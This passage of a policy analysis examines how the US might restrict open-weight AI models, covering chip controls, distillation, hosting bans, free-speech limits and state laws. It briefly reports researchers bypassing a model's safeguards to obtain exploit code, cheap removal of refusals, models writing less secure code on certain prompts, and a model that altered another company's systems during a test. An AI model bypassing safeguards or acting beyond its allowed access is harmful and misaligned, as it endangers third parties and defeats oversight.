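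Much of the economic benefit comes from models that nobody proposes to restrict. Demirer and colleagues found that most demand was for models well below the frontier, including nearly all demand for translation and role-play. Limiting hacking ability would do far more economic harm than limiting biological ability. Few customers need help with dangerous pathogens, but programming made up nearly half of recent traffic on OpenRouter. Programmers want models close to the frontier, and a model that is good at writing software tends to be good at attacking it.

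## How a ban or restriction would work, and where it could fail

A government that wants to restrict open-weight models has to decide whose behaviour to regulate. The options range from the suppliers of the chips used to train a model to the public agencies that buy products containing one. Rules on chip suppliers or developers can keep a model from being built or published, but many of the developers are in China, where American law is hard to enforce. The United States can easily regulate American companies that use a model or sell products containing it, but by the time they have the model, its weights are already public.

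| Point of control | What a rule would forbid | Who would have to obey | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training chips | Selling or renting advanced chips to certain developers | Chipmakers, dealers, data centres | Customs checks and audits of where chips end up |
| Distillation | Collecting a closed model's answers in bulk | Customers and resellers | Odd traffic on the closed developer's servers |
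| Publication | Publishing certain weights without permission | Developers within reach of the law | The files appear in public |
| Hosting sites | Distributing listed models | Repositories such as Hugging Face | Searches for known names and files |
| Cloud providers | Running listed models for customers | Cloud companies | Their own product lists, and customer checks |
| Business users | Building on listed models | Companies | Disclosure rules, audits, whistleblowers |
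| Government buyers | Buying products that contain listed models | Agencies and contractors | Declarations in contracts, audits |

### Training chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chips are easier to control than any other part of the AI supply chain because few companies can make them and smugglers have to move them physically. Sherman (2026) notes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on software and data have historically been far less effective than controls on physical goods.

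Developers have still found ways around the chip rules. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model behind R1, on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed to stay within the first version of the American limits. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours, which 2,000 chips could supply in about 58 days. To catch a training run of that size, inspectors would have to notice a few thousand chips among the millions sold each year. Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries and use them over the internet. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule to block this, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Data centres will now have to work out whether a customer in Malaysia, for example, is a front for someone else.

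Critics in Lawfare argue that denying technology to rivals has not kept the United States ahead. Chinese open models are only months behind, but nobody knows how far behind they would be if China could buy all the chips it wanted. Moonshot's shortage of computing capacity in July suggests that chips are scarce in China. Chip controls do not stop people from using models that are already public, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

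### Distillation

Closed developers already forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. They also have to do most of the detection, because they can see the traffic. Someone distilling a model can hide by spreading the prompts over many accounts. If 1,000 accounts each send 100 prompts a day, they collect ten million answers in 100 days, and each account's usage looks like that of a busy programmer. Resellers also make it harder to tell who the customer is.

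According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distil Claude in October 2026 and changed its service in response. It restricted customers' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation, which distillers had used to extract the model's reasoning, and separated its older models more strictly from its newer ones. Such measures make distillation more expensive, but they can't stop customers from keeping the answers they buy.

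It isn't clear how much would change if distillation stopped. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the training data. Uren cites Dean Ball of OpenAI, who didn't think distillation could explain away Kimi K3's performance, and Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and thinks distillation is becoming less important as training methods change. Ball's doubts carry some weight because OpenAI would benefit if people believed the opposite.

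Penalties for distillation also come too late to stop the spread of a model whose weights are already public. Other developers can download it and distil it again without accessing the American company's servers.

### What the Entity List does

Scott Bessent threatened to put distillers on the Entity List. Once the Commerce Department lists a foreign company, anyone who wants to send it goods, software or technology covered by American export rules needs a licence, which Commerce usually refuses. This can cut a developer off from legal supplies of American chips. The list does not forbid Americans to buy from the company or download its files, though people often mistake it for a ban on a company's products.

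Commerce listed Z.ai under its other name, Zhipu, in January 2025. Z.ai still published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 in 2026, and American companies hosted them. The listing may have slowed Z.ai down, but it didn't stop the releases or make the models illegal to use. Zhou reports that, as of mid-October 2026, Commerce had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation.

Axios reported that officials expected a listing to effectively require Americans to get a licence to access a lab's models. That is plausible for the lab's own online service, because customers send it code and technical documents, some of which may be controlled exports. It is harder to see how the requirement would apply to weights downloaded from Hugging Face, though cautious corporate lawyers might still tell their companies to avoid them.

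Treasury sanctions go further and can forbid almost all dealings with a company, but using an open model may involve no dealings with its developer. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash had neither paid a Chinese developer for the models they used nor had a commercial agreement with one. The main sanctions statute also exempts "informational materials", a term that arguably covers AI models, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

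Commerce's supply-chain powers are better suited because they cover technology coming into the country. In 2024 the department used them to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling or updating its antivirus software in the United States. The ban worked even on copies that people already had because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, whereas an open model keeps working without its developer.

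### The decision to publish

A rule on publishing weights could prevent their spread, and a breach would be obvious. But an American licence requirement would bind OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, which do not make the most capable open models. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot could ignore it unless they wanted something from the United States. The Chinese government could stop them from publishing, so its plans may matter more than the American government's. A developer trying to evade the rule could also have a foreign partner publish the files, or stage a leak.

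The United States came closest to controlling weights in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Its rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The rule also applied to some weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology, according to *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025). Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could send closed weights to most places without a licence, but not to countries under an arms embargo.

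The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, exempted published weights because it judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since no one would have reason to steal a model worse than one they could download for free. Each time a new open model took the lead among open models, more closed models could therefore become exempt. If open models trail closed ones by four months, each closed model would qualify for the exemption about four months after its release.

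The threshold would have missed many strong open models even without the exemption. A common estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵, well under half the threshold. DeepSeek's V3 uses only 37 billion of its weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴, or 3% of the threshold.

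The rule never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* notes that the rule would have imposed the first export controls on model weights.

Publishing a model's weights removes most control over them, for legal and practical reasons. American export rules generally do not cover material that anyone can freely obtain, and refusing a licence does not delete the copies that people in many countries already have. Just Security adds that controls on open models would force developers to verify users' identities, which would end open access, and would do little about domestic misuse. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that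 developers lose control once they publish, but thinks export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". Chips are the obvious candidate, and unpublished weights are another, because the developer still holds the only copies.

### Hosting sites and cloud companies

Most people get open models from a handful of large American companies. If the government outlawed a model, Hugging Face could delete it within minutes, and cloud companies could stop selling access. Nine providers were offering GLM-5.2 through OpenRouter the day after Z.ai published it, according to *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026). A ban would have ended sales by any American companies among them.

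Finding every copy is harder. A repository can identify exact copies by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of a file, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Comparing the weights themselves works better, because ordinary fine-tuning moves them only slightly. This would catch many derivatives uploaded under new names, but not a model distilled from the banned one, meaning trained to imitate its outputs, because that model has its own weights. The government would also have to decide whether a ban on Alibaba's Qwen, for example, covers its more than 113,000 derivatives on Hugging Face.

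People can also share files directly with each other over BitTorrent, which is how Meta's first LLaMA model leaked. GLM-5.2 is a 1.51-terabyte download, which takes about three and a half hours on a one-gigabit connection. When customers rent bare servers and load their own files, the cloud company may see only that the chips are busy. The Biden administration proposed making cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs, but the rules never took effect.

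MacCarthy thinks a ban would work well enough. Governments outlaw guns, child abuse images and copyright infringement even though determined criminals evade those laws. He argues that misusers need somewhere to get the weights and servers to run them on, and that a ban can reach both Hugging Face and the big cloud providers. He expects banned models to move to the dark web, where ordinary companies and users would avoid them as they avoid stolen credit cards. He concedes that servers and developers outside American jurisdiction would remain a problem. To address this, he proposes cooperating with China, and he would give Beijing a reason to cooperate by requiring every model sold in the United States to pass safety tests.

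MacCarthy exaggerates how much attackers depend on these companies, since a criminal group could run GLM-5.3 on a single server of its own. But he is right that many would-be criminals are lazy or unskilled, and that inconvenience would deter some of them.

The usual objection to a ban is that it would move misuse from hosts that can monitor their customers to private servers that nobody monitors. This outweighs the ban's benefit only if hosts would have caught more people than the ban deters. Suppose *N* people want to misuse a model. Without a ban, hosts catch a share *m* of them before they do harm, so N(1 − m) succeed. With a ban, a share *d* give up and the rest run the model privately without getting caught, so N(1 − d) succeed. The ban therefore reduces misuse if *d* is larger than *m*.

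If hosts catch 20% of 1,000 amateur attackers, 800 succeed. If a ban discourages 60% of them and nobody catches the rest, 400 succeed. But if the attackers are skilled hackers and the ban discourages only 10%, the number who succeed rises from 800 to 900. Nobody has measured what share hosts catch or what share a ban would discourage. The hacker who attacked South Korea's banks probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller and still got into several banks, which suggests that hosts currently catch a small share of attackers. If so, the government could try making hosts monitor better before banning the models they host. Stout, who wants to drop export controls that don't work, also thinks that companies providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse.

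### Businesses and government buyers

A rule against using Chinese models would affect many respectable companies. The House committees' investigation used Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, as case studies. Bot Mutiny reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on American servers, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. In the parts of the report that Bot Mutiny reviewed, the committees did not accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law.

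The committees found such use widespread but hard to track, and they headed one group of recommendations "Know What Is Running". A company may not know which models its own software uses. For example, an airline might buy customer-service software from a start-up, and that software might run on a model that a contractor fine-tuned from Qwen and renamed. To find out, the airline would have to ask the start-up, which would have to ask the contractor. An auditor might recognise Qwen by inspecting the weights, but could easily miss it if they could only talk to the chatbot.

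Disclosure would be useful even without a ban, because companies would know what to replace if someone found a backdoor. A ban on business use would do little about crime, as Dario Amodei pointed out in July.

Governments can restrict their own purchases more easily. They write the contracts, so they can require suppliers to declare which models they use and penalise false declarations. As with businesses, though, a contractor can only declare what its own suppliers have disclosed. Such a ban makes sense if the worry is espionage or dependence. It also gives suppliers a reason to avoid listed models in products for other customers, so they don't have to maintain two versions.

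The House committees are thinking of Huawei, whose equipment another House committee called a threat to American networks in 2012. Small rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to pay about $5 billion to replace it. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees expect removing Chinese models to take years and cost taxpayers billions too. That seems doubtful for most uses. Airbnb, for example, would only have to test a new model and redo its fine-tuning.

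### The June 2026 order

American officials tried one form of AI export control in June 2026, when they restricted foreign access to two closed Anthropic models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days, and commentators soon cited the coincidence as proof that restrictions fail. The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and from Willison.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
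| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | Commerce orders Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals; Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| 13 June | Z.ai offers GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service |
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2's weights |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
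| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 |

The order covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including those on Anthropic's staff. It arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality, so it cut off Americans' access too. The Commerce Department was responding to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to find several software flaws and write code to exploit one of them.

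The legal basis was shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce had long treated the use of software over the internet as a service, not an export, including in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. A Fable customer receives answers but never the weights. Commerce could argue that distillation lets customers extract the technology from those answers. The Harvard Law Review compares this with reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the machine-readable form. This is sometimes possible, but the export rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June. The law fits unpublished weights better, because someone who sends those files abroad transfers the technology itself.

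GLM-5.2 is weak evidence about whether restricting American models slows adversaries, although Sivesind (2026), in *Alert: China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding*, treats it as an early test and thinks the answer looks like "no". Z.ai had obviously trained the model before the 12 June order, so the order could neither have prevented nor caused its release. The order also did not address Chinese models or open weights. Eighteen days is far too short to find out whether keeping a closed model from foreigners slows their progress.

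GLM-5.2 had not really matched Mythos either. The comparison rests partly on a test by the security company Semgrep of a single kind of flaw, in which a website shows one customer's records to another who changes an identification number. Semgrep scored each system with

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where *P* is the share of reported flaws that are real and *R* is the share of real flaws that the system finds. GLM-5.2 scored about 39% and Anthropic's Claude Code 32% to 37%, but neither figure is a score for Mythos. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 later scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview. Sivesind does warn readers to treat the comparison with scepticism.

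There is better evidence that the order had little security benefit. Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and several weaker ones found them too, including the open model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tried could write the same exploit. If these results are right, blocking Fable denied attackers almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion. The conclusion also applies only to the behaviour in the report. Mythos 5 could do things that no open model could, so restricting it might have been worthwhile for other reasons.

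Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, sees the reversal as a sign that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere. But Commerce lifted the restriction after Anthropic built a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, so officials may have got what they wanted. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, and that OpenAI agreed without a shutdown.

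The episode does show how much regulating a closed model differs from regulating an open-weight one. With one letter, Commerce turned off a closed model worldwide the same day. It also got a new safeguard added for every customer. After 16 June, it could not do either of these things to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

### Whether weights are speech

Any American rule against publishing weights would probably be challenged in court under the First Amendment, which protects the freedom to publish. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. As Lawfare recounts, the State Department refused permission for both, Bernstein sued, and a district court held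 that the source code was speech, just like the paper. The court therefore found the licensing requirement to be an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a rule that makes people get permission before they speak.

The case did not settle the law for the whole country. An appeals panel agreed with Bernstein in 1999, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. From January 2000, people could publish encryption source code if they emailed the government the code's web address. Another appeals court ruled that year that source code is protected speech, but left open whether the export rules were lawful.

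Weights are a harder case than source code. The Bernstein court protected source code because programmers read it and learn ideas from it. Nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers that way, and no person chose them individually. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. It still describes limits on open releases as a form of prior restraint, but says a government approval system would probably be lawful. Another Lawfare essay argues instead that language models themselves have a strong claim to count as "pure speech" because they are made from human expression and model it.

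Whether a restriction survives a First Amendment challenge depends largely on which test the court applies. Most rules fail strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a rule serves a compelling purpose and is narrowly tailored to it. Courts use intermediate scrutiny when a rule targets what something does and not the ideas in it. The purpose must then be important, and the rule must not restrict much more speech than necessary. In 2001 a federal appeals court used intermediate scrutiny to uphold a ban on posting a program that broke DVD copy protection, although it accepted that the program was speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that limits on hazardous models could pass the same test.

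By that reasoning, a rule against releasing models that can write working browser exploits has a good chance of surviving in court, because it concerns what the model does. A rule against models that praise the Chinese Communist Party would be very hard to defend. A ban on all large open models would fall between the two, and the government would have to explain why it covers a harmless translation model. The digital-rights group CDT (2024) similarly told the Commerce Department that the government may have to tailor its measures on open models to satisfy the First Amendment.

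A Chinese company publishing a model from Beijing has no First Amendment rights, but in 1965 the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad. In January 2025 the court upheld a law barring app stores and hosting companies from distributing TikTok unless its Chinese parent sold it, mainly because of the danger that China would collect data on 170 million American users. That argument applies to a chatbot running on Chinese servers, but it is weak against a copy of Alibaba's Qwen model on an American server, which sends nothing to the company unless someone has hidden a way for it to do so.

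In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. This is sensible, because the protections would help developers even if courts decided they weren't required. The classic protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court said that such a board must decide quickly, and that if it wants to stop a film, it must go to court itself and prove its case there. The court must also rule promptly.

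Applied to weights, this would mean a published standard for what counts as dangerous, a deadline for testing, and a judge who could overrule the agency within weeks. Speed also matters commercially, because a model may be obsolete after a six-month wait for a licence. The June order would have failed almost all of these requirements. Commerce sent it without warning, did not explain the danger in detail, and left it to Anthropic to ask for access to be restored. A court could at least have reversed that mistake by restoring access. But if a judge wrongly allows the release of dangerous weights, no later ruling can undo it, so the agency would need to finish its tests before the deadline.

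## Rules and proposals in the United States, the European Union and China

In December 2026, developers in the United States and the European Union needed no licence to publish a model's weights, and the Chinese government had not yet stopped Chinese developers from publishing theirs. Some developers had duties when they published, mostly to test the model and disclose its risks. These duties depended mainly on how much computing went into the model, and sometimes on the developer's revenue or the wording of the model's licence.

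### American federal policy from 2024 to 2025

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report President Biden had ordered the previous autumn. NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to monitor them and be ready to act.

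NTIA assessed the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and older technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. Restrictions would have hurt researchers, small companies and competition in fairly predictable ways, but nobody could say how much harm they would prevent. NTIA therefore proposed that the government collect evidence about what the models can do, compare it with warning signs agreed in advance, and restrict access if those signs appeared.

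This was sensible advice, but the government has followed only part of it. CAISI tests the leading open models and publishes the results, but the government has not published any warning signs that would trigger a restriction. Officials can therefore learn that GLM-5.3 writes exploits about as well as Mythos Preview without having to decide whether to restrict it. President Trump revoked the order behind the report in January 2025.

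The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more favorable to open models. It left the decision to publish weights to the developer and said the government should create a supportive environment for open models, partly because American ones could become a global standard. It also directed CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks and to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. The plan is a statement of policy and imposes no duties on developers.

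### The voluntary review of 2026

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asks AI companies to let the government preview powerful models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials then wrote a framework for the reviews. It applies only to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, Ramkumar reported in the Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026). Companies can decline, though executives told the newspaper that skipping the review would be risky if someone later found a safety problem. Open-weight models are exempt, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett also reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026).

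Outsiders cannot check this because the White House has kept the text secret. Bot Mutiny reports that when the Protect Democracy Project sued for the records, the government withheld all 60 pages it found, including the seven-page framework. Axios described a clause under which nothing in the framework restricts open models after release. That is narrower than an exemption from testing before release, and the difference could matter to a company that first sells a model as a closed service and publishes the weights weeks later. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies have read the rules, while open-source developers were largely absent from the preview.

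MacCarthy thinks the exemption makes no sense, and blames it partly on a campaign by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a hacking test, an outside vendor's mistake gave the model internet access, and it altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, so under the reported exemption it could skip the review, even though publishing would make any problem harder to fix.

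One possible justification for the exemption is that open models trail closed ones by some months, so by the time an open model reaches a given ability, the government has probably already reviewed a closed model with the same ability. But reviewers may have accepted the closed model because its developer could monitor customers and block dangerous requests, and they would need to judge an open model without those protections. The exemption probably makes little difference for now, since the strongest open models are Chinese and the framework does not cover them. It would matter much more if an American company released the weights of a model near the frontier.

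The arrangement may not last. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that in October a federal task force under Jay Clayton was still working out the government's relationship with AI developers.

### The advisory on distillation

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that the companies extracted billions of tokens through resellers, shared subscriptions and grey-market proxies called "transfer stations", and that Moonshot used a significant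 amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

The advisory places no duties on people who publish or use open weights. Its three recommendations are that American AI companies look for suspicious traffic, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share what they find with each other. Altering answers could harm honest customers whom a company suspects by mistake, and they might never learn that their answers were altered.

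Some details of the accusation are odd. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. These include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had published R1 in January. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they give. They also list OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI published that model under a licence that lets anyone build on it. These problems don't refute the main charge, but they are a reason for care if the government uses the advisory to justify sanctions.

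### The House report of November 2026

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee published their joint report on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation. They made five findings:

1. American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to track.
2. Businesses choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the frontier, and no American open model matches them on price and performance.
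3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and American firms help to supply the training data.
4. Beijing uses open weights deliberately to make the world depend on Chinese AI, and the developers have started to charge for them.
5. The risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss some of the ways in which they behave differently.

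The case studies support the first finding well. Anysphere built Composer 2, its main Cursor model, on a base model from Moonshot, and the public learned this only when an independent developer discovered it. For the second, the committees cite a ranking in which the best American open model came tenth. The third is less certain. It relies on the agencies' advisory and on a press report that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year from Chinese labs, and the committees do not say they confirmed that report.

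For the fifth finding, Bot Mutiny reports, the committees cite an estimate that someone could spend $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. They also cite researchers who found that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions a politically sensitive topic. A company that tested such a model only with ordinary prompts would miss this. People can strip the refusals from an American open model too, so the two problems call for different remedies.

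The committees' 12 recommendations fall into five groups:

- **Build the American alternative.** The chairmen want the government to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing power and to have agencies use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.
- **Know what is running.** Companies should be able to find out which models are in the products they buy.
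- **Share threat information and strengthen defences.**
- **Impose costs on illicit extraction**, meaning distillation without permission.
- **Set durable rules and work with allies.**

The committees' proposals include a standard for recording where a model came from and an "AI bill of materials", which lists the models inside a product. Cursor's customers would have learned about Moonshot at once from such a list. The committees would also bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure such as power and water. Smalley adds that they want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically.

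The committees' main proposals would reduce the market for some published models without stopping anyone from publishing weights. An American start-up could still fine-tune Qwen and release the result, but contractors might have to avoid its model for federal work unless they got one of the narrow waivers. This is close to what the chairmen said they wanted in July, when they acknowledged that companies have practical reasons to use Chinese models and called for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications" (House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026)).

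The committees concede that running a Chinese model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China, as IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports. Their evidence also weakens their comparison with Huawei. DoorDash, which had significant deployments of 25 families of Chinese models, said that one might take six months to replace but that it could drop most of the others almost immediately.

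The White House may do less than the committees want. Two days before the report, Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), officials hoped to discourage such use without new restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule. Airbnb's guests would learn from its website that the company uses Qwen, but they would not learn about models hidden in software that Airbnb buys unless its suppliers also had to disclose them.

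### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a general restriction on publishing weights. Most of the bills that would affect open models are about China.

The harshest proposal was Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of January 2025, which would have banned imports of AI technology developed in China. Critics pointed out that downloading DeepSeek's weights could have become a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The No Adversarial AI Act, which Representative John Moolenaar and others introduced in June 2025, is much narrower. It would keep federal agencies from using AI made in China and other hostile countries, with exceptions for work such as research and testing. Businesses could still use Chinese models, and anyone could still publish them.

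Representative Bill Huizenga's bill of April 2026 targets distillation. It would require the government to identify organisations in China and Russia that improperly copy American models, then consider blacklisting them or using emergency economic powers against them, according to Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models* calls the bill the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and lists DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax among the possible targets. The bill would punish the developers of some open models but would not by itself remove weights they have already published.

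In September 2026 Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports. It is the only one of these bills intended mainly to help open developers.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is the bill that would most affect an American company publishing its own weights. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before release, and the bill expressly counts publishing an open model as a release. Anyone who released a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. This requirement is fairly close to what MacCarthy wants, but the threshold is high. Meta's Llama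 3.1 405B was trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so Meta could have published it without taking part.

### SB 1047 and modified copies

California came closer than Congress to regulating open weights. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers would have had to guard against "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from an attack on infrastructure.

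Open developers objected first to the bill's shutdown requirement, under which, before training a model, a developer had to be able to shut it down completely. Early versions did not make clear that this excluded copies on other people's computers, which the developer of an open model can't switch off. Businesses also feared that someone could one day delete a model they had built on. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, then amended it so that the requirement applied only to copies and derivatives under the developer's control, which meant an open developer could have complied by turning off its own servers.

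The treatment of modified copies was a more serious problem. The developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. A fine-tuned copy remained the original developer's derivative unless someone had spent more than $10 million, and a very large amount of computing, on the fine-tuning. If a criminal spent $4,400 training a covered model to stop refusing requests, the copy would still have counted as the original developer's derivative.

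Critics thought this was like blaming an engine maker for what a stranger does with the engine. Supporters replied that the bill required reasonable care, not perfection, and that a developer who knows how cheaply people can strip refusals should account for that before publishing. The supporters had the better argument about foreseeable changes. But developers could not have exercised care after release, so a developer whose model was dangerous without its safeguards would have had little choice but to withhold the weights. The bill would in effect have restricted the release of such models, though it contained no explicit restriction, and would mostly have added paperwork for harmless ones.

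Newsom instead justified his veto by writing that a law based on the size and cost of models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The low training costs of DeepSeek's models have since made his argument look stronger.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It drops the shutdown duty and the responsibility for modified copies, and relies mainly on disclosure. It applies to "frontier developers", who have used or plan to use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. When they release such a model, they must publish a short report on its intended uses and any restrictions on those uses.

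Those with revenue above $500 million a year, including affiliates, must do more:

- They publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it.
- When they release a model, they summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.
- They regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally.

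Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 applies to open and closed models alike, because its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. An open developer can comply fairly easily. It doesn't have to monitor private copies, since the deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it. A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's model does not become a frontier developer unless it uses enough computing power itself to qualify. But the law does not stop a company from publishing a dangerous model if the company is honest about the danger and follows its own framework. It would also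 be hard to enforce against a developer in Beijing with no assets in California.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which might have blocked some open releases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments of early 2026 removed that ban and brought most of the act into line with SB 53. Developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

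Both laws may still change. Starting by January 2027, California's technology department must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions. The federal government could also override both states' laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill, but that December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress had passed no override by October 2026.

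### The EU AI Act

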